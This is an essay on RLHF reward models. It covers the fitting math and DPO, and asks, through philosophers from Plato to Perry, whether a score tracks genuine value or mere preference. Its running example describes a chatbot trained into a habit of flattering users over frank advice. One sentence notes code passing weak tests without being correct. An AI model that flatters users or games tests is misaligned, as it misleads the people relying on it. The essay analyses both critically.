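# Whether learned reward models capture genuine value or only revealed desire

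## How a reward model is made and what the question asks

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward score. Chatbot developers train it on a large set of comparisons in which people said which of two answers was better, and then train a language model to give answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

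People who write about RLHF often describe the score as representing human values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), for example, describes reward models whose signals "reflect human values". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they had aligned their system at OpenAI to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. The difference between these descriptions reflects a much older dispute about whether things are good because people desire them, or whether people desire things because they are good, and so can desire the wrong things.

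### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user describes a plan for a small business and asks a chatbot whether it is sound. In answer A, the chatbot praises the idea and the user's energy. In answer B, it points out that each sale will cost more to fulfil than the customer pays, so the business cannot survive. An annotator, whose job is to compare answers, reads both and picks A.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* how to turn picks like this into a training signal for large neural networks. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and wanted behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors chose between two clips, each a second or two long, in three to five seconds on average. One network learned to predict the choices, and a standard learning algorithm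 trained a second network to raise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to train the backflip.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to the language model GPT-3. Their contractors, about 40 people, first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked the answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between two answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

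The fitting rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for scoring things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward score, and σ, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

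Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. If a share p of annotators choose A, the average loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p, which means a gap of log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds that an annotator picks A. So if 88 of 100 annotators pick the flattering answer, the best-fitting score for A is 2 higher than the score for B. The gap is 2 whether the praise charmed those annotators or they had good grounds for thinking B mistaken. (A real dataset consists mostly of different pairs, and the network has to generalise from one to the next, so the fit is never this exact.)

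Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other annotators about 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted an annotator's choice roughly as well as another annotator's choice did. This is decent evidence that the score captures annotators' choices, but it has no bearing on whether those choices were good.

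The formula also limits what a score can mean, because only differences between answers to the same prompt count. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model that training produces. The scale has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. A positive score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good. If both answers to the business question are terrible, one still wins the comparison. At most, the score could measure which answer to a given prompt is better, and by how much.

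The procedure allows only for random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators respond at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. These mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, so their effect shrinks with more data. But if annotators share a bias towards flattery, it recurs in every batch of labels, and the formula has no term to separate it from quality.

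In the last step the reward score steers the language model. Developers train the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for answers have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution: the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A scores 2 higher. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives A 88% of the time, the same share as among the annotators. With β at 0.5 it gives A 98% of the time. A majority taste among annotators can in this way become something close to a fixed habit of the chatbot. (Elle writes that any two reward models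 with the same rankings would train a language model to the same result, but on this solution the size of the gap matters too.)

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It writes the score as β times the log of the ratio between the trained and the starting model's probabilities for an answer, and puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The trained language model therefore defines an implicit reward score, and the question of what the score stands for applies equally to it.

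### Where developers still need preferences

Much current training doesn't use human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites automatically checkable outcomes as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists formal logic, factual look-ups and games among the other domains where this works. According to the guide, the main advantage of this method is that the reward doesn't depend on a learned reward model, which could be wrong. However, code can still exploit weak tests and pass without being correct.

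Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such check. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. The business question falls between these. Arithmetic can show whether each sale loses money, if the user has supplied the right figures, but a program cannot at present look up whether the whole answer is good advice, given what it leaves out and how the user will take it.

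*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, accordingly treats checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, which remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) provides some experimental support for this, from tests on fairly small open models that varied the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately. Gains in mathematics and code barely depended on either. Gains on open-ended prompts required a reward model, while training with an automatic checker levelled off whatever the prompts were. The result is a little circular as evidence about quality, because the judges that scored the open-ended answers encode the preferences in their own training data. Still, it suggests that developers who want answers people like will keep using reward models.

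### What the score could stand for

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a situation is the total future reward a system can expect from it if it keeps acting as it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the term this way. This sense is easy to confuse with the moral one at issue here, but an estimate of future reward can be perfectly accurate even when the rewards track nothing worth having. Lambert observes that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them.

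The technical literature does little to explain the moral sense of "value." *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 90% treated them as measurable. These figures need some discounting because the reviewers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training from human feedback, including those of Christiano and Ouyang, which made heavy reliance on preferences likely. The reviewers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is not much better than chance when most answers are the same. Still, the general finding is hard to dismiss, and it means readers usually have to work out what an author takes the score to measure.

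There are three main candidates.

- **Choice.** The score summarises what annotators picked. This much is true by construction, apart from errors of fit.
- **Desire.** The score measures what people want, which may or may not show in what they pick. The annotator who chose A may have enjoyed reading it and yet want users to get frank advice. The user may want praise, and want much more not to lose their savings.
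- **Desire-independent value.** The score measures something that is good whether or not anyone desires it. On this view B could be the better answer simply because it is true, or because it protects the user from ruin, even if nobody involved wants to hear it.

Choice, desire and value can differ in practice. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that what is good for people can differ systematically from the preferences their behaviour reveals, since people sometimes prefer things that harm them and sometimes scale down their wants to fit a life of deprivation. The business plan example shows that choice can differ from desire, value or both, but not which. Someone who thinks that all value depends on desire can agree that B is better, because the user wants a business that survives, or would want B on seeing the flaw. Someone who believes in desire-independent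 value also judges B better, but for a different reason. The two disagree only in cases where no desire, however well informed, favours the better answer, and those are harder to construct.

Two readings of the annotator's label apply across this list. On the constitutive reading, an answer is good because it is preferred. If annotators really do prefer A, then A is better, and a reward model that scores it higher is correct. On the evidential reading, a preference is fallible evidence that an answer is good. B may be better even if everyone preferred A, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will then reproduce the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the evidential reading in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as informative proxies for these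 but should not be the target of alignment.

Someone can hold both the constitutive reading about desire and the evidential reading about the label. On this view, what people want settles which answer is good, and an annotator's quick pick is a fallible sign of what people want. Anyone who holds the evidential reading therefore has to specify what the label is evidence of. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates evidence about some matter of fact from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. If 88 of 100 annotators choose the flattering answer, that is fairly good evidence of how people receive praise but poor evidence that the business is sound.

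Coyne also describes a role for annotators, which he calls authority, that resembles the constitutive reading. Annotators with authority give developers reasons because of who they are, for instance a representative sample of the public, whereas annotators who supply evidence do so because of what they say. Those with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. This role is weaker than the constitutive reading, because a panel with authority might entitle a developer to release the flattering chatbot even if flattery is the worse answer.

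The mathematics of the reward model fits either reading. Christiano and colleagues treat the score as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify what that factor is. It could be a passing reaction, a settled desire or a perception of what is good. Each would enter the loss in the same way, so the same labels produce the same scores on both readings. The readings differ over whether a reward model that ranks A above B has made a mistake, and deciding that takes an account of how choices relate to desires and how desires relate to the good.

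## The good as the object of desire, from Plato to Spinoza

Many ancient and medieval European philosophers held that people desire things because the things are good, or at least seem good. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza held the reverse, that people call things good because they desire them. Both sides had to explain why people want what ruins them. Their explanations differ over whether a choice can be a mistake and, if so, what the mistake is about.

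### The Euthyphro question

The best-known early statement of the problem is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant and is sure that the prosecution is holy. Socrates asks him what holiness is, and Euthyphro answers that it is whatever is dear to the gods.

Socrates objects that the gods quarrel. People settle disagreements about number by arithmetic and disagreements about weight with a scale. The disagreements that make enemies are about right and wrong or good and bad, and if the gods quarrel at all, they quarrel about these. One god will then love what another hates, so the same act will be both holy and unholy. Euthyphro revises his definition to say that the holy is what all the gods love.

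Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Unanimity is no help here. Every god could love every holy thing, and nothing else, whichever answer is right. Socrates argues for the first answer in four steps:

1. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is a carried thing.
2. Likewise, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. They don't love it because it is dear to them.
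3. Euthyphro agrees that the gods love the holy because it is holy.
4. So a thing's being dear to the gods comes from their love, while its being holy comes before their love and explains it. Being holy and being dear to the gods are therefore different.

Euthyphro, he concludes, has named something that happens to holiness and has not yet told him what holiness is.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, which Euthyphro grants without argument. He could have answered that the gods' love makes things holy, but then he would have had to admit that holiness gives the gods no reason to love one thing rather than another. The argument also swaps "holy" for "dear to the gods" in statements containing "because", where a swap can make a true statement false. For example, it is true that a man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but false that he is a bachelor because he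 is a bachelor. The argument still establishes the narrower point that nobody can consistently hold both that the gods love a thing for its holiness and that its holiness consists in their loving it, since the holiness would have to be there before the love that creates it.

This narrower result also applies to annotators. If they pick an answer because it is better, their choice cannot be what makes it better. A developer who tells annotators to choose the better answer, then defines "better" as whatever they chose, is in Euthyphro's position. On the constitutive reading, it would make more sense to ask annotators which answer they like.

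### What the tyrant wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young enthusiast for rhetoric, claims that orators have the power of tyrants because they can have anyone they please killed, exiled or stripped of property. Socrates considers rhetoric a branch of flattery, like cookery, which pleases the palate while medicine looks after the body. He replies that orators and tyrants do what they think best but almost nothing that they want.

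His argument starts from things people do for the sake of something else. A patient who swallows painful medicine wants to be healthy. A merchant who puts up with a dangerous voyage wants to be rich. Killing and exile are, in themselves, neither good nor bad for the tyrant, who resorts to them because he expects to gain. What people want is the good they are after, so the tyrant wants the killing only on condition that it benefits him. If it harms him, he has done what he thought fit and has not done what he wanted. ("Good" and "bad" here mean good and bad for the person acting, so the argument doesn't assume that the killing is immoral.)

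Polus calls this monstrous, and he has a point. In ordinary speech, a man who orders an execution and gets it has got what he wanted, even if it later brings him down. Socrates concludes the opposite because he describes what the tyrant wants by its aim, the tyrant's real benefit, rather than by the act he chose. His argument assumes that everyone wants what really is good for them, including people who have no idea what that is. This is much bolder than the fairly modest claim that everyone wants what seems good to them. The user with the failing business plan is an easier case than the tyrant because he already knows what he really wants.

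Polus offers a harder case in Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Archelaus has what he wanted and shows no remorse, so Polus thinks he is happy. Socrates replies that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust. This seems to make value independent of desire, since Archelaus's life can be bad for him even though it satisfies every desire Polus can find in him. Someone who thinks value depends on desire could still suppose that Archelaus has a hidden wish to be just. Socrates says something close to this when he tells Polus that both of them, and everyone else, believe doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

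Polus laughs and invites Socrates to ask anyone present, but Socrates won't take a vote. He says that in the law courts many reputable witnesses can defeat a man with false testimony. The only witness he wants is Polus himself, once Polus has answered his questions. So Socrates does use people's attitudes as evidence, but he gives more weight to a view that has survived questioning than to the first answers of many people.

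### Real and apparent good

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, saw a problem with the tyrant argument. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good, and finds difficulties with both answers. If people wish only for the good, then a person who chooses badly did not wish for what he chose, which is what Socrates told Polus. But if they wish only for what seems good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, only what seems good to each person, and opposite things seem good to different people.

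Aristotle says that the object of wish is, without qualification, the good, but that for each person it is the apparent good. In a good person the two coincide. He compares this to health. Truly wholesome foods are those that are wholesome for healthy people, although a sick person may need different foods and may also misjudge what is sweet or bitter. He says most people go wrong because of pleasure, which seems good to them when it is not.

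Aristotle calls the good person the "norm and measure" of things, which leaves an ambiguity much like the one in the *Euthyphro*. A measure could be an accurate instrument, in which case good people wish for things because they see that those things are good, or it could be a standard, in which case things count as good because good people wish for them. Aristotle's statement that the good person sees the truth in each case supports the first reading. But it gives no way to identify good people without already knowing what is good, and anyone choosing annotators for their judgement has the same difficulty.

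In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that desire follows opinion rather than the reverse, because thinking is the starting-point. People therefore come to want a thing because it seems good to them. He says this while explaining how something can cause motion without moving, as an object of desire does when it draws an animal towards it. His claim is about psychology, and it leaves open whether the thing is good, and even whether goodness depends on desire in some other way. Someone could therefore accept Aristotle's psychology and reject his view of value.

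### What everyone pursues

Aristotle also approves of a saying that the good is what everything aims at, which is odd if desire follows what seems good and what seems good often isn't. He cites the saying at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, after remarking that every art, inquiry, action and choice seems to aim at some good. As its translators note in a modern English edition, the saying doesn't follow from the remark. Each of these activities could aim at some good without all of them aiming at the same one.

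Eudoxus of Cnidus, a mathematician and astronomer of Plato's time, used the saying to argue that pleasure is the highest good, and Aristotle sets out his argument in Book X of the *Ethics*. Eudoxus observed that all creatures, rational or not, pursue pleasure. He thought that each creature finds its own good just as it finds its own food, and inferred that what is good for all of them, and what all of them pursue, is the highest good. He added that every creature avoids pain, the opposite of pleasure, and that nobody asks what the point of pleasure is. He also argued that pleasure makes any other good, such as a just act, more worth choosing. Aristotle remarks that people trusted these arguments more because of Eudoxus' character than on their merits, since he was unusually self-controlled and plainly wasn't defending his own indulgences.

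In the comparison with food, an animal's appetite is a decent guide to what will nourish it, but the appetite doesn't make the food nourishing. Eudoxus likewise treats pursuit as evidence of what is good, and this evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that creatures are built to find what is good for them. *Eudoxus' Hedonism*, a modern reconstruction, treats this naturalism as an important part of the background. On this reading, the argument is about what animals pursue when their choices are natural and fitting, which excludes many of the choices people actually make.

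Aristotle accepts only part of Eudoxus' argument. He uses a reply of Plato's to reject the claim that pleasure is the highest good. A pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, but adding something to the highest good could not make it better. Eudoxus' point that pleasure improves a just act therefore shows only that pleasure is one good among others. But Aristotle also dismisses the critics' claim that what all things aim at need not be good. "What everyone believes really is true," he answers, and whoever attacks such a belief will hardly have anything more credible to put in its place. The critics might have a case if only mindless creatures pursued pleasure, but intelligent ones do too. Warren, a historian of ancient philosophy, reads the discussion as Aristotle working towards his own view of pleasure between opposed camps, so Aristotle's account of the debate may not be neutral.

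The defence is weaker than Aristotle's tone suggests, because a belief that everyone shares could still be wrong. It also seems to conflict with his statement in Book III that pleasure misleads most people. The two are consistent if universal pursuit shows only that pleasure is *a* good, while the usual mistake is to rank a particular pleasure above something better. On this view, people's desires are good evidence that a thing has some worth, but much poorer evidence about which of two things has more. That is awkward for reward models, which learn only from comparisons. Nearly everyone enjoys praise, which supports the view that praise is worth something but gives little reason to think a chatbot should praise a doomed business plan instead of pointing out the flaw.

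Aristotle also noticed how people draw conclusions from one another's behaviour. In the chapter before, he considers a moralist who condemns pleasure and is then seen pursuing one. Because most people don't make fine distinctions, onlookers conclude that he really thinks all pleasure desirable, although his conduct showed only that he wanted a particular pleasure on one occasion.

### Aquinas: knowing a cause by its effect

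Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, took Aristotle's saying that goodness is what all desire and explained why it is true. In *Summa Theologiae*, he says that the essence of goodness is to be in some way desirable, but that a thing is desirable only so far as it is perfect, because everything desires its own perfection. "Perfect" here means complete for a thing of its kind, as an eye is when it can see, and a thing is complete so far as it actually is what it could be. Goodness and being are therefore the same in reality, and the word "good" adds only the thought that the thing is desirable. Blindness is bad, whatever anyone feels about it, because it is the absence of sight, which belongs to an eye.

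Aquinas explains in his commentary on the *Ethics* why the good is described through desire. Nothing comes before the most basic things that could explain them, so they have to be explained through what follows from them, as causes are explained through their effects. The good sets appetite in motion, so philosophers describe it by that motion, much as someone might describe a magnet by the iron it attracts, even though the iron doesn't make it magnetic. D'Arcy, in *St. Thomas Aquinas*, puts the point in terms close to the Euthyphro question, saying that for Aquinas a thing is desirable because it is good, not the reverse.

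So "what all desire" cannot mean what most people would vote for, and Aquinas rules out that reading in several other ways. In the *Summa*, he says the phrase means that whatever anything desires has the nature of a good, not that everything desires one particular thing, so there is no common object to vote on. (He does think that all things desire God in a sense, because every perfection is a likeness of God's.) "All" also includes things that have no opinions, such as plants, which God directs towards their good as an archer directs an arrow. The formula also covers people who desire evil, since they want it only in so far as they think it good. The formula would therefore still be true if everyone in a town wanted the same harmful thing, and their desire would not make that thing less harmful.

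This last point depends on a difference between the will and other kinds of appetite. Aquinas, in the second part of the *Summa*, argues that a natural tendency, such as a plant's, follows from what the thing is, and so tends towards a real good. The will follows from what a person has in mind, so a person can will something that isn't truly good as long as they apprehend it as good. A human choice is thus a less direct sign of the good than a plant's growth, because it depends on a thought that can be false.

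Aquinas also explains how a choice can be wrong without being senseless. He sorts goods into the useful, the pleasant and the virtuous, meaning whatever is worth wanting for its own sake. Some pleasant things are desirable only because they are pleasant, and can do harm. Some useful things, like his example of bitter medicine, are desirable only for what they lead to. On this scheme, the annotator who prefers the flattering answer has responded to a real kind of good, since praise is pleasant, but is wrong to treat that answer as better when the user needs a useful but unpleasant one.

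If people desire even evil "as good", then no desire could count against the claim that all desire is for the good, and the claim begins to look like a rule about how to use the words "desire" and "good". Aquinas can reply that the claim has some content, because it implies that whatever a person wants has something actually good in it, however slight. But if that good may be slight, a single desire is very weak evidence about what is best overall.

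The causal reading also relies on Aquinas's theology. He argues that a natural desire cannot be in vain, because God, the First Mover, gives the inclination. This allows him to reason from appetite back to the good with some confidence. Someone who rejects this theology can still think that desires respond to real goods, but needs another reason to expect them to be reliable.

### Scotus: two kinds of love

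Every thinker discussed so far assumed that people seek what is good *for themselves*. The tyrant kills for his own benefit, and in Aquinas each thing desires its own perfection. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote about a generation after Aquinas, thought this accounted for only one of the will's two basic affections. Hare (2010), in *Scotus on Morality and Nature*, explains that Scotus took these affections, one for advantage and one for justice, from Anselm of Canterbury, and held that every act of will stems from one or the other. According to *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus*, a doctoral thesis, the affection for advantage inclines people to love a thing because it suits them and tends to run to excess, while the affection for justice inclines them to love it for its own sake.

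Scotus also imagined a being whose will had only the affection for advantage. It would want its own happiness as much as it could, with nothing in it to restrain that desire. He thought human beings do have such a restraint, and that this is part of what makes them free. In his *Ordinatio*, a commentary on the standard theology textbook of the time, he argues that the will need not enjoy its final end even once the intellect has grasped it.

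Scotus' disagreement with Aquinas is narrower than it may appear. Scotus doesn't deny that the will aims at goods, and Aquinas thought that people could love God more than themselves. Scholars also dispute exactly what role the two affections play in Scotus' ethics. But he does reject the idea that all wanting is ultimately wanting one's own happiness. An annotator might pick the frank answer because she would find it useful herself, or because she thinks users are owed the truth even though she hates reading bad news.

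### Hobbes and Spinoza reverse the order

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explained desire without treating the good as its cause. He described appetites and aversions as small motions in the body towards things and away from them. A man calls the object of his appetite good and the object of his aversion evil. Hobbes adds that people always use these words relative to the speaker, and that nothing is simply and absolutely good. Since a man's body is constantly changing, the same things can't always cause the same appetites in him, and it is even less possible for everyone to want the same thing.

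This is close to the view that nothing is by nature an object of wish and there is only what seems good to each person. Aristotle found that view unsatisfying, but Hobbes accepts it. He also denies that there is a greatest good of the kind "the old moral philosophers" wrote about. He holds that happiness is not the repose of a satisfied mind, and that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped.

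Hobbes's remark that people *call* good whatever they desire doesn't by itself show that they can't be wrong about what is good. They might call good whatever they want and often be wrong, just as they call true whatever they believe. His further claim, that no common rule of good and evil comes from the nature of the objects themselves, leaves nothing for them to be wrong about. The argument for that claim is fairly weak. Aristotle and Aquinas would also expect desires to vary, since they think people often misjudge what is good. Hobbes can still argue that his account is simpler, because if bodily motions explain why people want things, there is no need to suppose that a further goodness draws them.

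For Hobbes, a person can choose badly by his own standards only by failing to foresee a consequence he is averse to. Most actions have a long chain of consequences, some of which he will want and some of which he will hate. When the good in the chain seems to outweigh the evil, Hobbes says, writers call the whole the apparent good. The person who sees furthest along the chain deliberates best and gives the best advice. Someone who foresees everything and wants the result can't be mistaken about whether it is good.

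When people's desires conflict, Hobbes thinks the common rule has to come from a person. In a state this is the sovereign, and elsewhere it may be an arbitrator whom the parties agree on. The arbitrator's decision becomes the rule; it isn't a discovery of which side was right. Coyne calls much the same role authority when annotators fill it.

Spinoza states the reversal more sharply in the *Ethics*, published in 1677 after his death. He argues in Part III that everything strives to keep itself in being. In human beings this striving is appetite, and desire is appetite that a person is conscious of. He concludes in a note to the ninth proposition that people judge a thing to be good because they strive for it and want it, never the other way round. This contradicts the order in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. Later in Part III he gives the example of a miser, who thinks that plenty of money is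 the best thing and poverty the worst.

Spinoza sounds like Hobbes in the note, but Part IV of the *Ethics* gives a more complicated account. He repeats there that "good" and "bad" refer to nothing positive in things considered in themselves. The same music, for example, can be good for a melancholy person, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. But he then defines the good as what people *certainly know* to be useful to them, and he counts a thing as useful if it brings them nearer to a model of human nature that they set before themselves. By this definition, a miser who wants more money and calls it good may be wrong, since the money may do nothing to strengthen him or may make his life worse.

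Part IV also contains a proposition that everyone necessarily desires what he judges to be good, which seems to put judgement before desire again. Spinoza can probably hold both claims, because he says that a judgement of good or evil is just a feeling of joy or sadness that the person is aware of. The judgement that moves people to act is thus already a state of their striving. His mature position still differs from both Aquinas's and Hobbes's. He holds that nothing would be good for a person without that person's striving, but that passing wants are often poor guides to what the striving requires. He ties virtue to success in preserving one's own being, and denies that someone driven by confused ideas is acting from virtue at all.

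### The business plan again

In the earlier example, 88 of 100 annotators pick the flattering answer. For Aquinas, their choice shows that the answer seemed good to them and that something about it very likely is good, such as the encouragement it gives. Whether it is the better answer depends on what advice is for, and the 88 can be wrong about that, so their choice is only fallible evidence that it is better.

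For Hobbes, the 88 call the answer good because it attracted them, and their attraction isn't evidence of any further goodness, because there is none. The 12 who chose the frank answer saw nothing that the others missed, unless they foresaw a consequence. The user will hate losing his savings, so an adviser who foresees the loss gives better advice even by Hobbes's standard. But that standard depends on what the user wants. If he understood exactly what would happen and still wanted the praise more, Hobbes would have no grounds for calling the flattering answer worse for him, whereas Aquinas could still say that he had chosen the pleasant over the good.

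Aquinas and Hobbes would also disagree about what more labels would add. Aquinas would expect little from another thousand annotators with the same weakness for praise. Hobbes would count them as a thousand more appetites, each of which determines only what that annotator calls good. Someone would still have to decide whose appetites count, and how much, to combine them into a single score for the answer.

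## Modern arguments over whether desire makes things good

Philosophers since the nineteenth century have continued the dispute between Hobbes and Aquinas, though many ask a narrower question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes what is good without qualification from what is good *for* someone. A frank answer about a business plan might be good for the user because it helps him keep his savings, or it might be good without qualification because it is honest, whoever benefits. Several of the best arguments that desire makes things good concern only well-being, meaning what is good for the person who has the desire. These arguments could succeed without settling whether desire also determines what is good overall.

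### From "desired" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He conceded that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way, so he looked for something like the evidence of the senses. His argument runs as follows:

1. The only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
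2. In the same way, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it.
3. Each person desires his own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all of them together.
5. People desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it.
6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

The fifth step looks false, because some people want virtue or money for its own sake. Mill replies that these things began as means to happiness and became parts of it by association, as money does for someone who would rather have it than spend it.

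In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked the second step. "Visible" means *able* to be seen, but "desirable" means what people *ought* to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. People's desire for a thing shows only that they can desire it. Moore asked whether desires can also be bad, and pointed out that Mill himself wrote of a "better and nobler" object of desire.

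Moore is right about the word "desirable", but he also accuses Mill of trying to prove that "good" means "desired". Mill wrote only that desire is the "sole evidence" of what is desirable. People find out that a thing is visible by seeing it, but their seeing it doesn't make it visible. Mill may similarly have thought that people find out what is worth wanting by wanting it.

The word "sole" creates a separate problem for this weaker claim. People can check what they see by touch or with a camera, but if desire is the only evidence of what is desirable, only another desire could show that a desire is mistaken. Mill allows some filtering, because he separates desire from will. A person may go on willing from habit what he no longer desires, and Mill says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". An annotator who picks the longer answer out of habit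 would therefore give Mill no evidence about which answer is better.

The fourth step has a gap too. Even if my happiness is a good to me and yours is a good to you, it doesn't follow that the total is a good to either of us. Pooling many annotators' preferences into one score requires some principle to fill the same gap.

### Moore's open question

Moore gave a more general argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the same book. He argues that, for any proposed definition of "good", we can ask whether the thing it describes is itself good. One of the more plausible definitions is that the good is what we desire to desire. If we desire to desire A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and Moore finds this question as intelligible as whether A is good. If the definition were correct, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to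 desire A, and he thinks nobody has anything so complicated in mind. He allows that what we desire to desire may always be good, but denies that this is what "good" means. He concludes that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* separates this from an older argument that Moore also used. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then telling someone that pleasant things are good would tell them only that pleasant things are pleasant, and would give them no reason to pursue those things. Arthur Prior, a historian of the subject, found this argument in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth. It applies fairly directly to reward models. A developer who defines "better" as "chosen more often by annotators" can't then recommend a chatbot's answers by saying they are better,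 since that would only repeat that annotators chose such answers more often.

The standard reply to the open-question argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. When chemists first proposed in the 1780s that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, people who understood the word "water" could sensibly wonder whether this was true, even though it was. So an open question shows at most that "good" and "desired" differ in meaning, not that goodness and being desired are different properties. Critics of Moore add that a correct analysis may be far from obvious, since otherwise philosophers could never learn anything by analysing a concept. In 1989 David Lewis defended a refined version of the definition that Moore had used as his example.

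The reply removes an obstacle to identifying goodness with being desired, but gives no reason to do so. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because its composition explained how water behaves. Someone who thinks that goodness is a matter of being desired must similarly show that desire explains what goodness does.

### Perry's theory of interest

The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry developed the fullest theory of this kind in *General Theory of Value* (1926). He held that any object acquires value when someone takes an interest in it, much as anything becomes a target when someone aims at it. By "interest" he meant any attitude or disposition for or against something, including liking, wanting, willing and their opposites. On this theory, value is an ordinary fact. Other people can observe that someone has an interest in a thing, and that person can be wrong about what the thing is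 like or whether it will satisfy him.

Perry also offered three main measures of whether one thing is better than another: how intense an interest is, which things the person prefers, and how many interests the object satisfies. A reward score comes closest to the third. The flattering answer in the earlier example would have the same score if the 88 annotators who picked it had hardly cared and the other 12 had cared a great deal. Still, Perry's theory supports the constitutive reading about as strongly as any theory could. If the picks express interests, the only further facts about value that the reward model could leave out are the interests of people who weren't asked.

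The main argument for theories like Perry's is that they explain why people are drawn to what is good for them. If something is good for a person because he wants it, he will naturally be drawn to it. Peter Railton, in his 1986 paper *Facts and Values*, said that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if it might fail to engage him in any way. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the debate, agrees that it is hard to believe we can benefit a woman by giving her things that will never impress her. People who distrust paternalism tend to find this persuasive, because it means no one can impose a life of opera and philosophy on a person who is bored by both and correctly claim that it is good for her.

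Heathwood lists other considerations in the desire theory's favor. Desires are natural facts, so the theory fits a scientific picture of the world, although philosophers dispute whether its rivals fit any worse. Virtually everyone desires knowledge and friendship, which can explain why they seem good independently of desire. The theory also avoids Robert Nozick's objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them, so the machine would leave many of their desires unsatisfied.

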